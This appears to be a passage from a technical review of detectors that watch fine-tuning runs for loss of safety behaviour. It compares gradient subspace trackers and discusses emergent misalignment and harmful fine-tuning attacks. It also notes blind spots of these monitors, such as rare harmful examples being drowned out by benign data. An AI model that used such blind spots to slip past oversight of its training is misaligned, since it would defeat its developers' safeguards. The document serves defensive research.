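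It doesn't explain why the increase was confined to the last layers while the middle layers became even flatter. That pattern could show which matrices a detector should weight more heavily late in a run. But Guo and colleagues took their second measurement after the 100 examples had damaged the model's safety behavior, so it's unknown whether the eigenvalue rises before the model starts complying with harmful requests.

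### An abrupt turn in a rank-1 adapter

The direction of training can also change suddenly. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that the direction of a rank-1 LoRA adapter changed abruptly as emergent misalignment set in, with a peak in the size of the gradient. If such a turn occurred reliably, a detector could look for it without any reference directions.

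Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. At each step, they measured the displacements from the adapter's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine between these two displacements is −1 when the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 when it turns back the way it came.

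They found a sharp rise in the cosine around step 200, but it did not line up with the rise in misaligned answers. When they then trained the model on safe advice and on risky advice again, the cosine rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient had only one clear peak, near step 200, which they considered spurious.

This refutation is weaker than it first appears because its measurements come from different setups. The turn at step 200 came from the rank-1 run, but the misalignment scores compared with it came from a run with rank-32 adapters on every target matrix. The plot of gradient sizes also comes from the larger setup. A proper test would take all three measurements from one run. Still, the many later turns are a problem for any detector that treats a turn as an alarm. If successive movements were pure noise, the expected cosine would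 be about 0, well above the −1 of a straight path, so a peak may only mean that the adapter had briefly stopped making steady progress.

The size of the gradient has its own confounder, answer length. The gradient was smaller during training on safe advice, but the safe answers were also considerably longer than the risky ones, and averaging a loss over more tokens can produce a smaller gradient. Differences in length had already misled Rao and colleagues once, when the model seemed to recover from misalignment after about 40 safe examples and then to resist further bad training. Once they matched the answer lengths, they could misalign it again.

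Even if a turn were confirmed, it would provide little information about refusal. Rao and colleagues found no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests, which agrees with the earlier observation that emergently misaligned models typically still refuse such requests.

### How long a safety gradient keeps its direction

A detector with fixed reference directions becomes less accurate as the directions that matter for safety rotate. Qi, Wang and colleagues measured this rotation. They computed the safety gradient of each weight matrix, kept its top 32 patterns, and repeated the calculation after k more training steps. Their retention measure is

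R(k) = ⟨G₀, Gₖ⟩ / (||G₀|| ||Gₖ||),

where G₀ and Gₖ are the earlier and later versions and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. It is the cosine between the two, so 1 means no rotation and a negative value means a reversal.

They measured the cosine between the old and current gradients on four models with 7 to 30 billion weights, each trained on four tasks. After 16 steps, the cosine averaged over the weight matrices was still above 0.8 in all 16 combinations. At a cosine of 0.8, which is an angle of 37 degrees, a movement along the current gradient would measure 80% of its true size along the old one. That is accurate enough for an alarm with some margin. If the gradient turned by that much every 16 steps, each time in a new direction, the cosine after the full 80 steps of their runs would be about 0.33.

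Old directions remained useful for longer than this suggests. On two of the models, Qi, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with several versions of their defense. Adjusting the weights once for safety lowered the attack success rate by 13.4 percentage points on average. Also using the directions from that first calculation to weaken harmful updates for the rest of the run increased the reduction to 20.2 points. Recalculating the directions every 16 steps, with a new safety adjustment each time, increased it to 24.4 points, so most of the benefit came without recalculation.

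The figure of 16 steps doesn't carry over to other training runs, however. Qi, Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000025. Guo and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of the same rank and scaling at 0.0002, which is 80 times as high. If rotation depends mainly on how far the weights move, 16 steps in the first study correspond to about a fifth of a step in the second. Retention would be easier to compare across runs if it were measured against the distance the weights have moved instead of the number of steps.

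It's also unclear how much of the measured change is rotation. Each gradient came from only 50 harmful prompts, and Qi, Wang and colleagues don't report the cosine between two estimates made at the same step with different prompts. If that cosine were 0.85, a cosine of 0.8 after 16 steps would mean the gradient had hardly turned.

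## Algorithms that track a subspace while training runs

Each gradient comes from one small batch, so its direction depends partly on which examples are in that batch. A subspace tracker smooths out this variation by keeping a running estimate of the gradients' leading directions. It stores a few directions for each weight matrix and adjusts them when a new gradient arrives, without keeping the old gradients.

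A detector can use a tracker in two ways. The first is to follow the leading directions of the run's own gradients, which requires no safety data. The detector can then compare these directions with its reference directions or check whether they turn suddenly. The second is to update the reference directions, which become less accurate as the model changes. This requires the company to compute new gradients on refusals or other safety examples during the run. The same algorithms work for both uses because they don't depend on where the gradients come from.

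Some detectors only measure how much of a gradient lies along fixed reference directions, so they don't need a tracker. With 20 directions, this takes one matrix multiplication, about half the computation of the least demanding tracker below. A tracker is worth the extra computation when the company wants to know which directions persist from batch to batch, or when the reference directions have to change.

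### The cost of decomposing every gradient

Singular value decomposition is the most direct way to find a gradient's leading directions. For an m × n matrix with m ≤ n, it takes on the order of nm² operations. That is about 69 billion for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and practical algorithms take about ten times as many.

Decomposing the gradients of all 224 large weight matrices in Llama-2-7B once would take roughly 270 trillion operations, while a training step on 4,000 tokens takes about 170 trillion. A detector that did this at every step would therefore do more arithmetic than the training itself. Multiplying an m × n gradient by r stored directions takes only mnr operations, or 0.34 billion for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 20.

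Decomposing every gradient takes too much computation mainly in full fine-tuning. With LoRA of rank 16, the matrix B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and decomposing its gradient takes about ten million operations. A company that offers only LoRA can therefore decompose every gradient, and would use a tracker only to average over batches.

### Periodic decomposition

An algorithm can reduce computation by decomposing a gradient only occasionally. *GaLore* (2024) introduced this method to save memory during training. Every T steps, GaLore decomposes the current gradient and keeps its top r directions as the columns of a matrix Q. Until the next decomposition, it projects each gradient G onto these directions, runs the Adam optimizer on the smaller matrix QᵀG, and maps the result back to the dimensions of the full weight matrix.

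Adam normally stores two running averages for each weight, or 2mn numbers for an m by n matrix. *GaLore 2* (2025) gives GaLore's requirement as mr + 2nr. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 20 directions, this reduces storage from 33.6 million numbers to about 246,000. A detector needs only the directions, which are 81,920 numbers.

Published timings of GaLore appear inconsistent. *SubTrack++* (Rajabi, Nonta and Rambhatla, 2025) reports that training a model with 1 billion weights for 2,000 steps took 975 seconds with ordinary training and 1,730 seconds with GaLore, which is 77% longer. *Ori* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase of only 3% for a model of the same size.

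Both groups refreshed the directions every 200 steps. If the refreshes account for all the extra time, each took about 75 seconds in both studies. The hardware differed, so the close match must be partly coincidence. Training steps took half a second in Rajabi and colleagues' study and 12.6 seconds in Luo and colleagues'. Fine-tuning on small batches has short steps, so the 77% figure is the better guide to the extra time a detector would add.

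A refresh discards the old directions and computes new ones from a single batch. Between refreshes, the directions don't change. With T = 200, the five-step attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 25-step runs on 100 benign examples would both end before the first refresh. Refreshing every few steps would solve this but bring back most of the computation that infrequent refreshes avoid.

A detector also has to track whichever side of the weight matrix its reference directions are on, whereas GaLore tracks the shorter side because that saves the most memory. For a feed-forward matrix with 11,008 outputs and 4,096 inputs, GaLore tracks input directions. If the reference consists of output directions, as it does for the difference between aligned and base weights, the detector has to track the output side as well.

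### Oja's rule

Oja's rule, from 1982, turns the current estimate toward each new vector. For one direction q of length 1 and a gradient g, the update is

q ← q + η (g · q) g, rescaled to length 1,

where η is the step size. Suppose the estimate is (1, 0), the gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the step size is 0.5. The inner product is 0.6, so the rule adds 0.3 times the gradient, or (0.18, 0.24). The result, (1.18, 0.24), points 11.5 degrees away from the old estimate. The gradient itself was 53.1 degrees away.

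If the gradient stays the same, each step divides the tangent of the angle between the estimate and the gradient by 1 + η||g||², which is 1.5 here. The estimate comes within 10 degrees of the gradient after five steps, or after 42 with a step size of 0.05. The step size therefore determines how quickly older gradients lose their influence on the estimate.

For r directions and a gradient matrix G, the update is

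Q ← orthonormalize(Q + η G GᵀQ).

The last operation makes the directions orthogonal and unit-length again. Without it, they would all gradually turn toward the same leading direction. The tracker stores only Q, and the two multiplications take 2mnr operations, or 0.7 billion for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 20 directions.

The tracker's speed also depends on the size of the gradient. When the steps are small, a gradient one tenth as long turns the estimate about a hundredth as far, so the tracker nearly stops when gradients shrink late in a run. One batch with a very large gradient can turn the estimate most of the way toward that gradient. Scaling every gradient to the same length prevents both problems, but gives batches that barely change the model as much influence on the estimate as batches that change it a lot.

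Oja's rule is also slow to adapt to an entirely new direction. If the gradient is at right angles to the estimate, their inner product is zero and the estimate doesn't move. In 4,096 dimensions, a random new direction is typically about 89 degrees from the old one. At a step size of 0.5, the estimate then takes 15 steps instead of five to come within 10 degrees.

All the algorithms in this section also ignore the sign of a gradient, because they track energy. Suppose the gradients along direction A alternate between +1 and −1, while those along direction B are always 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, 100 steps of plain gradient descent move the weights by 0 along A and by 10 along B, but a tracker ranks A first, with 100 times as much energy as B. A detector can reduce this problem by tracking a running average of the gradients, such as the one Adam already keeps, in which the gradients along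 A mostly cancel. It still needs a signed projection to distinguish movement toward refusal from movement away from it.

### PAST and its forgetting factor

Projection approximation subspace tracking (PAST) comes from signal processing. It looks for the directions that best reconstruct the vectors seen so far, and gives older vectors less weight. With a forgetting factor β of 0.9, a vector from ten steps ago counts about 35% as much as the newest one. For a new vector x, PAST computes

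y = Qᵀx, e = x − Qy, k = Py / (β + yᵀPy),

and then updates

Q ← Q + e kᵀ, P ← (P − k yᵀP) / β.

Here e is the residual, the part of x that the current directions can't reconstruct. P is an r by r matrix that acts as an inverse measure of the energy accumulated in the tracked directions, so a new residual turns them less as that energy grows. PAST has "approximation" in its name because it never recalculates y for old vectors after the directions change.

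If many vectors of length 1 have arrived along (1, 0) and β is 0.9, P settles at 0.1. The vector (0.6, 0.8) then gives y = 0.6, e = (0, 0.8) and k = 0.064. The new estimate is (1, 0.051), which is 2.9 degrees from the old one. If the same vector keeps arriving, the estimate takes 16 steps to come within 10 degrees of it. Once P has adjusted, PAST gives the same result if all the vectors are ten times as long, unlike Oja's rule.

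PAST processes one vector at a time, which takes about 3mr operations per vector, and it stores mr + r² numbers. A weight matrix's gradient has thousands of columns, and processing all 4,096 takes about 1 billion operations. The forgetting factor should apply once per training step, not once per column. If β = 0.99 were applied per column, the first column of a gradient would have almost no weight by the time the tracker reached the last.

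PAST also doesn't keep its directions exactly orthogonal, so a detector has to orthonormalize them before computing energy fractions or principal angles.

### GROUSE and movement between subspaces

A tracker can also treat the whole subspace as a point in the Grassmannian, the set of all subspaces of a given dimension, and move that point. *Online Identification and Tracking of Subspaces from Highly Incomplete Information* (Balzano, Nowak and Recht, 2010) introduced GROUSE, which moves the point by gradient descent and is designed for vectors with many missing entries.

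For a complete vector x, GROUSE first computes the coefficients w = Qᵀx, the projection p = Qw and the residual x − p. It then forms y = p + a(x − p), with a between 0 and 1, and updates

Q ← Q + (y/||y|| − p/||p||) wᵀ/||w||.

The GROUSE update replaces the single direction p with y (*Streaming PCA and Subspace Tracking*, 2018) and leaves the part of the subspace orthogonal to p unchanged. It also keeps the directions orthonormal, so GROUSE avoids the separate orthonormalization step that Oja's rule needs (*Subspace Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, 2018).

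In the two-dimensional example, p is (0.6, 0) and the residual is (0, 0.8). With a = 1, the estimate turns the full 53.1 degrees in one step. With a = 0.5, it turns 33.7 degrees in the first step and is within 10 degrees of the new direction after the second.

The full step makes the subspace contain the newest vector exactly, so it is right only if the vectors contain no noise. *Global Convergence of a Grassmannian Gradient Descent Algorithm for Subspace Estimation* (2015) sets the step from an upper bound on the noise, so the subspace turns less when the residual could be noise. A detector would need a step much smaller than 0.5 in any case, because a gradient with 4,096 columns turns the subspace 4,096 times per training step.

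GROUSE stores mr numbers and takes about 3mr operations per vector. It has no forgetting factor; instead, the step size controls how long old directions last. If the step size decreases over time, the estimated subspace settles, but the tracker can no longer follow later changes.

### Frequent Directions and its error bound

Frequent Directions keeps a compressed record, or sketch, of all the energy the gradients have accumulated. *Even Simpler Deterministic Matrix Sketching* (Liberty, 2022) defines the sketch as a matrix C with few nonzero eigenvalues. When a new gradient X arrives, the algorithm computes the eigenvalues of C + XXᵀ, subtracts the ℓ-th largest from all of them, and sets any negative results to zero, which leaves at most ℓ − 1 directions.

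Suppose ℓ is 2, the sketch holds an energy of 10 along "east", and every new gradient adds an energy of 3 along "north". After the first gradient the energies are 10 and 3, and subtracting 3 from both leaves 7 and 0. The next two gradients reduce east to 4 and then to 1. After the fourth the energies are 1 and 3, and subtracting 1 from both leaves only north, with an energy of 2. By then north has contributed 12 units in total, compared with east's 10.

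Keeping only the larger direction at each step would not work, because north, at 3, would be discarded every time in favor of east, at 10, however many gradients arrived. *Coresets and Sketches* (2016) gives this kind of drift in the data as the reason for the subtraction.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee that the other trackers lack. If the rows of X now stand for all the gradient vectors so far, B is the sketch in the same form, and X_k is the best approximation of X with k directions, then for every k below ℓ

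||XᵀX − BᵀB|| ≤ (||X||² − ||X_k||²) / (ℓ − k),

as *Revisiting Co-Occurring Directions* (2020) states it. The left side is the largest error in the accumulated energy of any single direction. If the top 20 directions hold 90% of the energy and ℓ is 40, the error is at most 10%/20, or 0.5% of the total. The sketch never overstates a direction's energy, so a direction with 2% of the total must appear with at least 1.5%.

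This guarantee may still be too weak for a detector. In an earlier example, a drift that seriously damaged refusal had only 0.25% of its energy along the refusal gradient. To guarantee that the sketch contains any trace of a direction with so little energy, ℓ would have to be more than 60.

Frequent Directions also never discounts old vectors, so its leading direction can be slow to change. If 100 unit vectors arrive along (1, 0) and all later ones arrive along (0.6, 0.8), the leading direction takes 292 more steps to come within 10 degrees of (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the sketch by a forgetting factor at each step fixes this, and the guarantee then applies to the discounted energy.

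The usual version keeps 2ℓ rows to save time. With ℓ = 40, it stores 327,680 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and takes about 5 billion operations per gradient. In the experiments in *Frequent Directions* (2015), processing a matrix with 1 billion entries took about three minutes. At that rate, one gradient of this size would take three seconds, and all of Llama-2-7B's gradients would take about 20 minutes. A detector would need a much faster implementation on GPUs.

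### SubTrack++ and Ori

Recent trackers for language models can follow gradients in hundreds of large matrices. They were built to save optimizer memory and judged by how well the models trained, so their results don't establish that the tracked directions are accurate enough for an alarm.

SubTrack++ gets its initial directions from a decomposition of the first gradient and then adjusts them, usually every 200 steps. With the current gradient G and the tracked directions as the columns of Q, it computes the part of G that the directions miss, R = G − QQᵀG, and uses −2R(QᵀG)ᵀ as the derivative of the error with respect to Q. It keeps only the largest rank-one component of this derivative and uses it to rotate one linear combination of the tracked directions. For an m × n gradient and r directions, this takes on the order of mnr operations, compared with nm² for a decomposition.

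Rajabi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model for 2,000 steps, which took 1,518 seconds with SubTrack++, 2,716 with GaLore and 1,056 with ordinary training. Peak memory was 25.5 GB with SubTrack++, 26.0 with GaLore and 34.9 with ordinary training.

The tracker alone did not improve training per step. On the 1-billion-weight model, replacing GaLore's decompositions with the tracker left the loss at 6.53. Adapting Adam's averages to the new directions and recovering the discarded part of the gradient lowered it to 4.51. The evidence that the tracker is more robust to noise comes from a test on the Ackley function, a standard artificial optimization problem, rather than from language-model gradients.

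A detector that reuses this method has to reverse the sign of the printed update, which turns the directions along the slope of the error and would therefore increase the error. The size of the turn is the step size times the strength of the slope, which grows with the square of the gradient's length. If new data triple that length, the directions turn nine times as far. In fine-tuning experiments on one model, Rajabi and colleagues used step sizes from 0.1 to 100 for different tasks, so a step size that suits one customer's data may turn the directions far too fast or too slowly for another's.

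Ori updates the directions every 20 steps with a variant of Oja's rule called Oja++, which adds half of the directions first, then a quarter, and so on. In a fixed setting, this means its speed doesn't depend on the gaps between neighboring singular values, which can be very small in language-model gradients.

For a 1-billion-weight model at rank 128, Luo and colleagues report that the optimizer's memory use peaked at 0.25 GB, compared with 0.34 GB for GaLore and 2.49 GB for Adam. Each step took 12.72 seconds, compared with 12.97 for GaLore and 12.60 for Adam. The extra 0.12 seconds over Adam lengthens these steps by only about 1%, but it would lengthen the half-second steps in Rajabi and colleagues' tests by about a quarter.

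Luo and colleagues tried updating the directions at intervals from every 200 steps down to every 10, and training improved with each shorter interval. Carrying over the old directions also helped. Each update starts from 0.99 times the old directions plus 0.01 times a matrix of random numbers. With the random part added, Oja's rule can find directions it would otherwise miss.

If an old direction has length 1, adding the random part moves the starting point about 33 degrees away from it, because a random column of 4,096 numbers scaled by 0.01 has length 0.64. The later Oja updates should remove much of this error, but a detector would register any that remains as movement in the gradients.

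Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how much energy the tracker misses compared with the best possible directions, but the bound isn't informative at the settings they used. At rank 8 on their smallest model, with the movement they measured, the bound falls below 100% of the energy only with more than 40,000 updates per refresh, whereas Ori makes eight, each on 256 columns of the gradient.

Their experiments used one collection of web text and standard fine-tuning tasks. They warn that with mixed data, the most common kinds of text could dominate the leading directions and suppress rare but important signals. This is a serious limitation for a detector, because a few harmful examples among many benign ones would produce such a rare signal. Feeding the tracker one example's gradient at a time wouldn't remove the problem, since the harmful examples would still contribute little of the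 total energy.

### Refreshing the safety directions in SafeAnchor

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses safety directions as its reference and updates them between stages of fine-tuning. During each stage, the method blocks most of the movement along those directions. Guo, Wu and Yiu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medicine, then law, then code.

The method first computes the Fisher matrix of the LoRA weights on 500 examples, which include refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. It keeps enough leading eigenvectors to account for 90% of the eigenvalue total, about eight per adapter. After each stage, it repeats the calculation on the adapted model, places the old and new directions side by side in one matrix, computes that matrix's singular value decomposition, and keeps enough singular vectors to hold 90% of the energy.

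When one old direction is merged with one new direction, the result depends on the angle between them. If they are 30 degrees apart, the direction halfway between them holds 93% of the energy, so the merged subspace contains only that direction. Beyond about 37 degrees, the merged subspace needs two directions. Merging therefore averages the old and new directions when the change is small and keeps both when it is large. Every direction enters the merge with length 1, whatever its eigenvalue, so the merge doesn't account for how important each direction was.

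The safety directions changed slowly. The average cosine between the directions at consecutive stages was 0.87 to 0.91, and between the first and last stages it was 0.82. Random subspaces of the same size would have given 0.006. When directions are this similar, merging them should discard most of the new variation, which is consistent with the number of directions staying nearly constant at about eight.

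Refreshing the directions helped, but most of the protection came from the first estimate. The original model scored 91.4 on a combined measure of refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, and ordinary LoRA training reduced that score to 43.6. The score was 85.2 with the full method and 80.1 with the version that didn't refresh the directions.

SafeAnchor's published algorithm starts a new adapter for each stage. In LoRA, the effect of a change to B depends on the current A, so the same direction can mean a different change to the model in a new adapter. A detector can avoid this problem by keeping one adapter for all stages or by storing directions of the full weight matrix.

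Each refresh took 12.4 minutes on two A100 processors, and a training stage of 938 steps took about two hours, so refreshing once per stage is practical. Refreshing every 16 steps, as the ASCENT defense does with its own safety directions, would take about 12 hours per stage. Using 100 examples instead of 500 should cut those 12 hours to about two and a half, and the final safety score with 100 examples was still 83.1.

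### Slow and fast trackers

A tracker that updates slowly can miss a real change, but one that updates quickly follows the noise in each batch. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the gradients from a five-step attack make up 5% of the tracker's total weight when the attack ends, compared with 41% for a factor of 0.9. For a 25-step attack, the shares are 22% and 93%, respectively.

The faster tracker's estimate is also noisier. Suppose every gradient is (1, z), where z varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The true leading direction is (1, 0) and never changes. A tracker with a forgetting factor of 0.9 will typically be about 9 degrees off, and one with a factor of 0.99 about 3 degrees off. An alarm set at 5 degrees would often give false alarms with the first tracker.

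A tracker designed to move slowly will produce estimates close to its earlier ones whatever the gradients do, as Thomas (2026) points out in *No Subspace to Track*, so its steady readings don't prove that the gradients have a stable subspace. Storing 20 directions for each of Llama-2-7B's large matrices takes well under 1% of the memory used by its weights, so a company could run a fast and a slow tracker side by side. A lasting gap between their estimates would suggest that the data had changed, while a brief one could come from a single unusual batch.

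The table compares the algorithms for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 20 directions. The speed column gives the number of training steps each algorithm takes to move its estimate from 53 degrees to within 10 degrees of a new direction. The speeds are for the two-dimensional example, with one vector of length 1 per step.

| Algorithm | Numbers stored | Operations | Speed | Effect of a sudden change in the data |
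|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic decomposition, every 200 steps | 81,920 | About 690 billion per refresh | Up to 200 steps | No change until the next refresh, then new directions from a single batch |
| Oja's rule, step size 0.5 | 81,920 | 0.7 billion per gradient | 5 steps | A gradual turn, slower if the new direction is almost perpendicular and faster if gradients grow |
| PAST, forgetting factor 0.9 | 82,320 | 1 billion per gradient | 16 steps | Old directions fade at a fixed rate |
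| GROUSE, half the residual | 81,920 | 1 billion per gradient | 2 steps | Directions change one at a time, and one unusual vector can displace a direction |
| Frequent Directions, ℓ = 40, after 100 steps | 327,680 | 5 billion per gradient | 292 steps | The old direction leads until the new one has accumulated enough energy |
| SubTrack++, step size 0.5, every 200 steps | 81,920 | 1 billion per update | Up to 400 steps | One combination of directions turns at each update, farther if gradients grow |
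| Ori, every 20 steps | 81,920 | Several billion per update | Depends on its settings | Several Oja steps at the next update, starting from the old directions plus noise |

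## How much of the measured movement is sampling noise

The leading directions of a run's gradients turn both because the model changes and because each batch contains different examples. Thomas separated the two effects by measuring how far the directions turn when the model doesn't change.

### Two samples at the same step

The main experiment used Pythia-160M, one of the open models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released for research on training. Thomas computed a weight matrix's gradient on eight passages of Wikipedia text, then on eight other passages with the same weights, as if splitting one batch in two. Each half gave a set of 128 leading directions. The distance between two sets of r directions is

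√(2r − 2 Σ cos θᵢ),

where the θᵢ are the principal angles. It is zero when the subspaces coincide and reaches its maximum, √(2r), when they are at right angles.

The directions from the two halves differed by 0.725 of the maximum distance, averaged over four weight matrices. Over a full refresh interval of training, the directions moved by 0.742 of the maximum. Nearly all of the apparent rotation was therefore present before the model took any training steps.

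Two random sets of 128 directions in this model's 768-dimensional space would score about 0.80, below the maximum, so both measurements are close to what chance would give.

The floor set by sampling noise also rose during training, from 0.648 after 1,000 steps of Pythia-160M's original training to 0.710 at the end. Thomas describes the movement above the floor as a few percent of the maximum at every stage. But if the directions also moved by 0.742 early in training, the movement above the floor at step 1,000 was about nine percentage points.

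Thomas also reports distances of 96.7% to 99.6% of the maximum between refreshes while training Pythia-1B. These figures are suspicious because they exceed the distance between random subspaces, which is about 89% for 128 directions in 2,048 dimensions. They may come from comparing singular vectors one by one, which counts reshuffling within a subspace as movement. The comparison of 0.725 with 0.742 doesn't have this problem.

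### The reproducible rank

The reproducible rank is the number of leading gradient directions that two independent batches have in common. Thomas calculates it as the sum of cos² θᵢ, so a partial match counts as a fraction. For Pythia-160M it was about 39 of 128, ranging from 31 in an attention output matrix to 48 in an attention input matrix.

Thomas repeated the test on larger models with four passages per gradient. The table also includes the values that random subspaces would give, calculated from the models' widths.

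| Pythia model | Width | Distance between halves | Distance between random subspaces | Reproducible rank | Rank expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 50 | 32 |
| 160M | 768 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 38 | 21 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 33 | 16 |
| 1B | 2,048 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 25 | 8 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 25 | 6 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 21 | 4 |

Chance explains much of the trend behind Thomas's conclusion that the instability grows with scale, because 128 random directions overlap more in a narrow model than in a wide one. Subtracting the overlap expected by chance leaves 17 to 19 directions at every size. A stricter correction, which assumes that some directions match exactly and the rest are random, gives about 30 for the smallest model and 18 for the largest.

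The result isn't peculiar to Pythia. The reproducible rank was 29 for Qwen2.5-3B and 25 for Llama-3-8B, again out of 128.

### Why nearly equal singular values make directions unstable

The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far an eigenvector can turn when noise changes a matrix. In the version that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove, the angle θ between the old and new eigenvectors satisfies

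sin θ ≤ 2||E|| / gap.

Here ||E|| is the largest factor by which the noise matrix E can stretch any vector, and the gap is the distance between the eigenvector's eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue. The same noise can therefore rotate an eigenvector much farther when the gap is small.

Adding noise of 0.01 to the two zero entries of a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) turns its leading eigenvector by 0.6 degrees. If the first row is (1.01, 0) instead, the same noise turns the eigenvector by 32 degrees. In the second case the bound on sin θ is 2, which is no restriction because a sine never exceeds 1.

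The gradients of Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B resemble the second case. Between a few and about 20 directions hold half of the energy, and the remaining singular values decline smoothly. The 128th is on average 0.5% larger than the 129th, or about 1% larger in energy. Thomas found no jump larger than about 3% in this tail.

A small gap permits a large rotation but doesn't guarantee one, so the evidence for instability comes from the split-batch control. For a whole subspace of r directions, the bound is

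√(Σ sin² θᵢ) ≤ 2√r ||E|| / (λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁),

where λᵣ and λᵣ₊₁ are the eigenvalues on either side of the cutoff. Only the gap at the cutoff matters. Directions inside the subspace can mix freely without moving it, so a detector should compare subspaces instead of individual singular vectors.

### Averaging more batches

If the weaker singular values were pure sampling noise, averaging 64 gradients would shrink them by a factor of eight. In Thomas's measurements, they shrank by a factor of only about 2.5 to 4. Thomas infers that they mostly reflect real gradient components whose strengths decline without a gap.

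In four models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, the distance between the two halves fell by only 24% to 29% when each half contained 64 times as much data.

The directions that define the subspace would settle with enough data, but a fine-tuning run may never supply that much. On the fitted curve for the tail, neighboring singular values near the 128th still differ by about 1%, and the sampling noise keeps shrinking as the sample grows. Thomas's conclusion that no amount of averaging would define the subspace is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

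A small fine-tuning set makes it possible to remove sampling noise. With 100 examples and batches of 20, five batches cover the whole set, and averaging their gradients at fixed weights gives the exact gradient for that customer's data, although the directions still depend on which examples the customer supplied.

### Rotation alarms, trackers and fixed directions

An alarm triggered by rotation of the gradient subspace would mostly reflect which examples were in the batch. To correct for this, a company can split a batch in half at the same step, measure the distance between the two halves' gradient subspaces, and count only the rotation beyond that distance. In the Pythia-160M experiment, this would leave a rotation of 0.017 of the maximum.

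A slow tracker's smooth path doesn't show how much of the measured movement is sampling noise. One test is to run two trackers from different random starting directions, each on its own half of every batch. If both paths are smooth but the trackers never approach each other, the smoothness comes from the tracking algorithm.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AIM-ZO*, analyze a tracker that applies Oja's rule to a model's activations. Once the tracker has settled, the main terms in the bound on its squared error are proportional to

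ω² / (η²γ²) and Kησ² / γ,

where ω is the speed of the true subspace, η the step size, γ the gap, K the number of directions and σ² the average squared size of the observations. The left term measures lag and the right one noise. Halving the gap quadruples the lag term and doubles the noise term. A different step size can reduce one of them only by increasing the other, so tuning can't make up for a missing gap.

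A subspace can hold much of the gradient's energy even when its directions aren't reproducible. Xie and colleagues' 128 tracked directions held 52% to 95% of the gradient's energy during fine-tuning on a small language task. GaLore's directions held about 70% when Thomas trained Pythia-1B. When the tail is nearly flat, many different sets of directions hold about the same energy, so a high share doesn't show that the tracked directions are the right ones.

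Projecting gradients onto a fixed safety subspace avoids the problem because the directions don't change with the batch, but the readings still have sampling variance. Suppose the signed projection on one safety direction has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across batches. We learn almost nothing from a single reading, but the average of 100 independent readings has a standard error of 0.05.

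Squaring each reading before averaging loses much of this advantage. The average square would be 0.26 with the signal and 0.25 without it, a difference too small to detect with 100 readings. A detector should therefore average the signed projections before squaring. The reference directions also come from a sample, so they need their own split-sample test.

### Strong directions in which little learning happens

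Even a reproducible direction may contribute little to learning. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) looked for the directions in which the loss of small image classifiers had the highest curvature. With ten image classes, the gradient soon lay almost entirely in the top ten directions. The subspace spanned by these ten directions changed little over hundreds of steps, while the next ten directions changed quickly. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning happens mostly inside this stable subspace.

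Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained small image and text classifiers until the gradient lay almost entirely in the steepest directions. The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each update in those directions, but training went on as well as before when they removed that part and kept the small remainder.

They explain the result with a loss shaped like a long, narrow valley, such as ½(1000x² + y²). At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.8% of its energy lies along x. But moving x to zero lowers the loss by only 0.05, while moving y to zero lowers it by 0.125. Batch noise keeps pushing the weights slightly up the steep walls, and each gradient step mostly moves them back down.

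When Song and colleagues switched to computing each update from the full training set, the weights settled on the valley floor and the gradient no longer aligned with the steep directions. *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (2024) presents a theorem that gradients end up in the steepest directions, but applying the update from its proof sketch to this valley gives the opposite result. At a learning rate of 0.0001, each step shrinks the gradient by 10% along the steep direction, x, and by 0.01% along the flat direction, y, so the gradient soon points mostly along y.

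Averaging gradients at the current weights wouldn't remove this effect, because the noise has already moved the weights off the floor of the loss valley. Gradients from two large batches would both point down the valley wall. A direction can therefore pass the split-batch test and still show little about where training is taking the model.

Common optimizers make the movement of the weights differ even more from the gradients. In a small transformer that Song and colleagues trained with Adam and momentum, the effective learning rate averaged 0.0004 in the steepest directions and 2.66 in the others.

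*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same split when several machines train copies of a model and periodically average them. The steep directions do matter for stability. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), training that left them out from the start often diverged at larger learning rates. Song and colleagues used small classifiers, so their result is a reason to check drift as well as gradients in language models, but it doesn't prove that the same valley exists there.

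### Safety gradients and finished fine-tuning runs

Thomas's split-batch tests used pretrained models, general text and 128 directions per matrix. They did not use refusals or other safety data, and Thomas excludes LoRA. With a LoRA rank of 16, the gradient of each adapter matrix has at most 16 directions, so it is impossible to estimate 128.

These results are compatible with the strongly concentrated safety gradients that Zhang, He and colleagues measured. Thomas also found a small, strong core, and most of the instability lay outside it. Refusals resemble one another more than random Wikipedia passages do, so their shared core should be stronger.

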